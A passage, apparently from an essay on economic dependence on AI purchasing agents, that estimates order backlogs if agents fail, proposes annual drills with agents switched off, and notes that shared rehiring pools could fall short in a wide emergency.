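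(120 − 30) × 12 = 1,080 orders.

This may be tolerable if most of the orders are for office supplies. If 50 of the 120 are urgent, she can't keep up even by ignoring the rest. The company could test this by switching the agents off for two days each year and having staff place the orders by hand. The drill would also expose missing knowledge, such as which supplier accepts orders only by telephone.

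Companies' reports so far suggest that dependence is still low. Few of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had shrunk their workforce, and people still appeared to be involved in most of the agent actions that Anthropic examined. But neither finding measures *H* directly, and a company can keep its headcount while its staff forget how to do the work.

Averages would also hide the companies that matter most. A pump maker can wait three weeks for bearings, but a hospital can't wait that long to find out which drugs its patients need, and a payment network may have only minutes. If agents run such services, dependence on them will become dangerous there long before most manufacturers notice any dependence of their own. Drills at single companies could also be too reassuring, because in a wider emergency many companies would be hiring from the same pool. If 1,000 manufacturers each planned to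 rehire three buyers, they would need 3,000 people, but after ten years in which nobody trained for the job there might be only 600.
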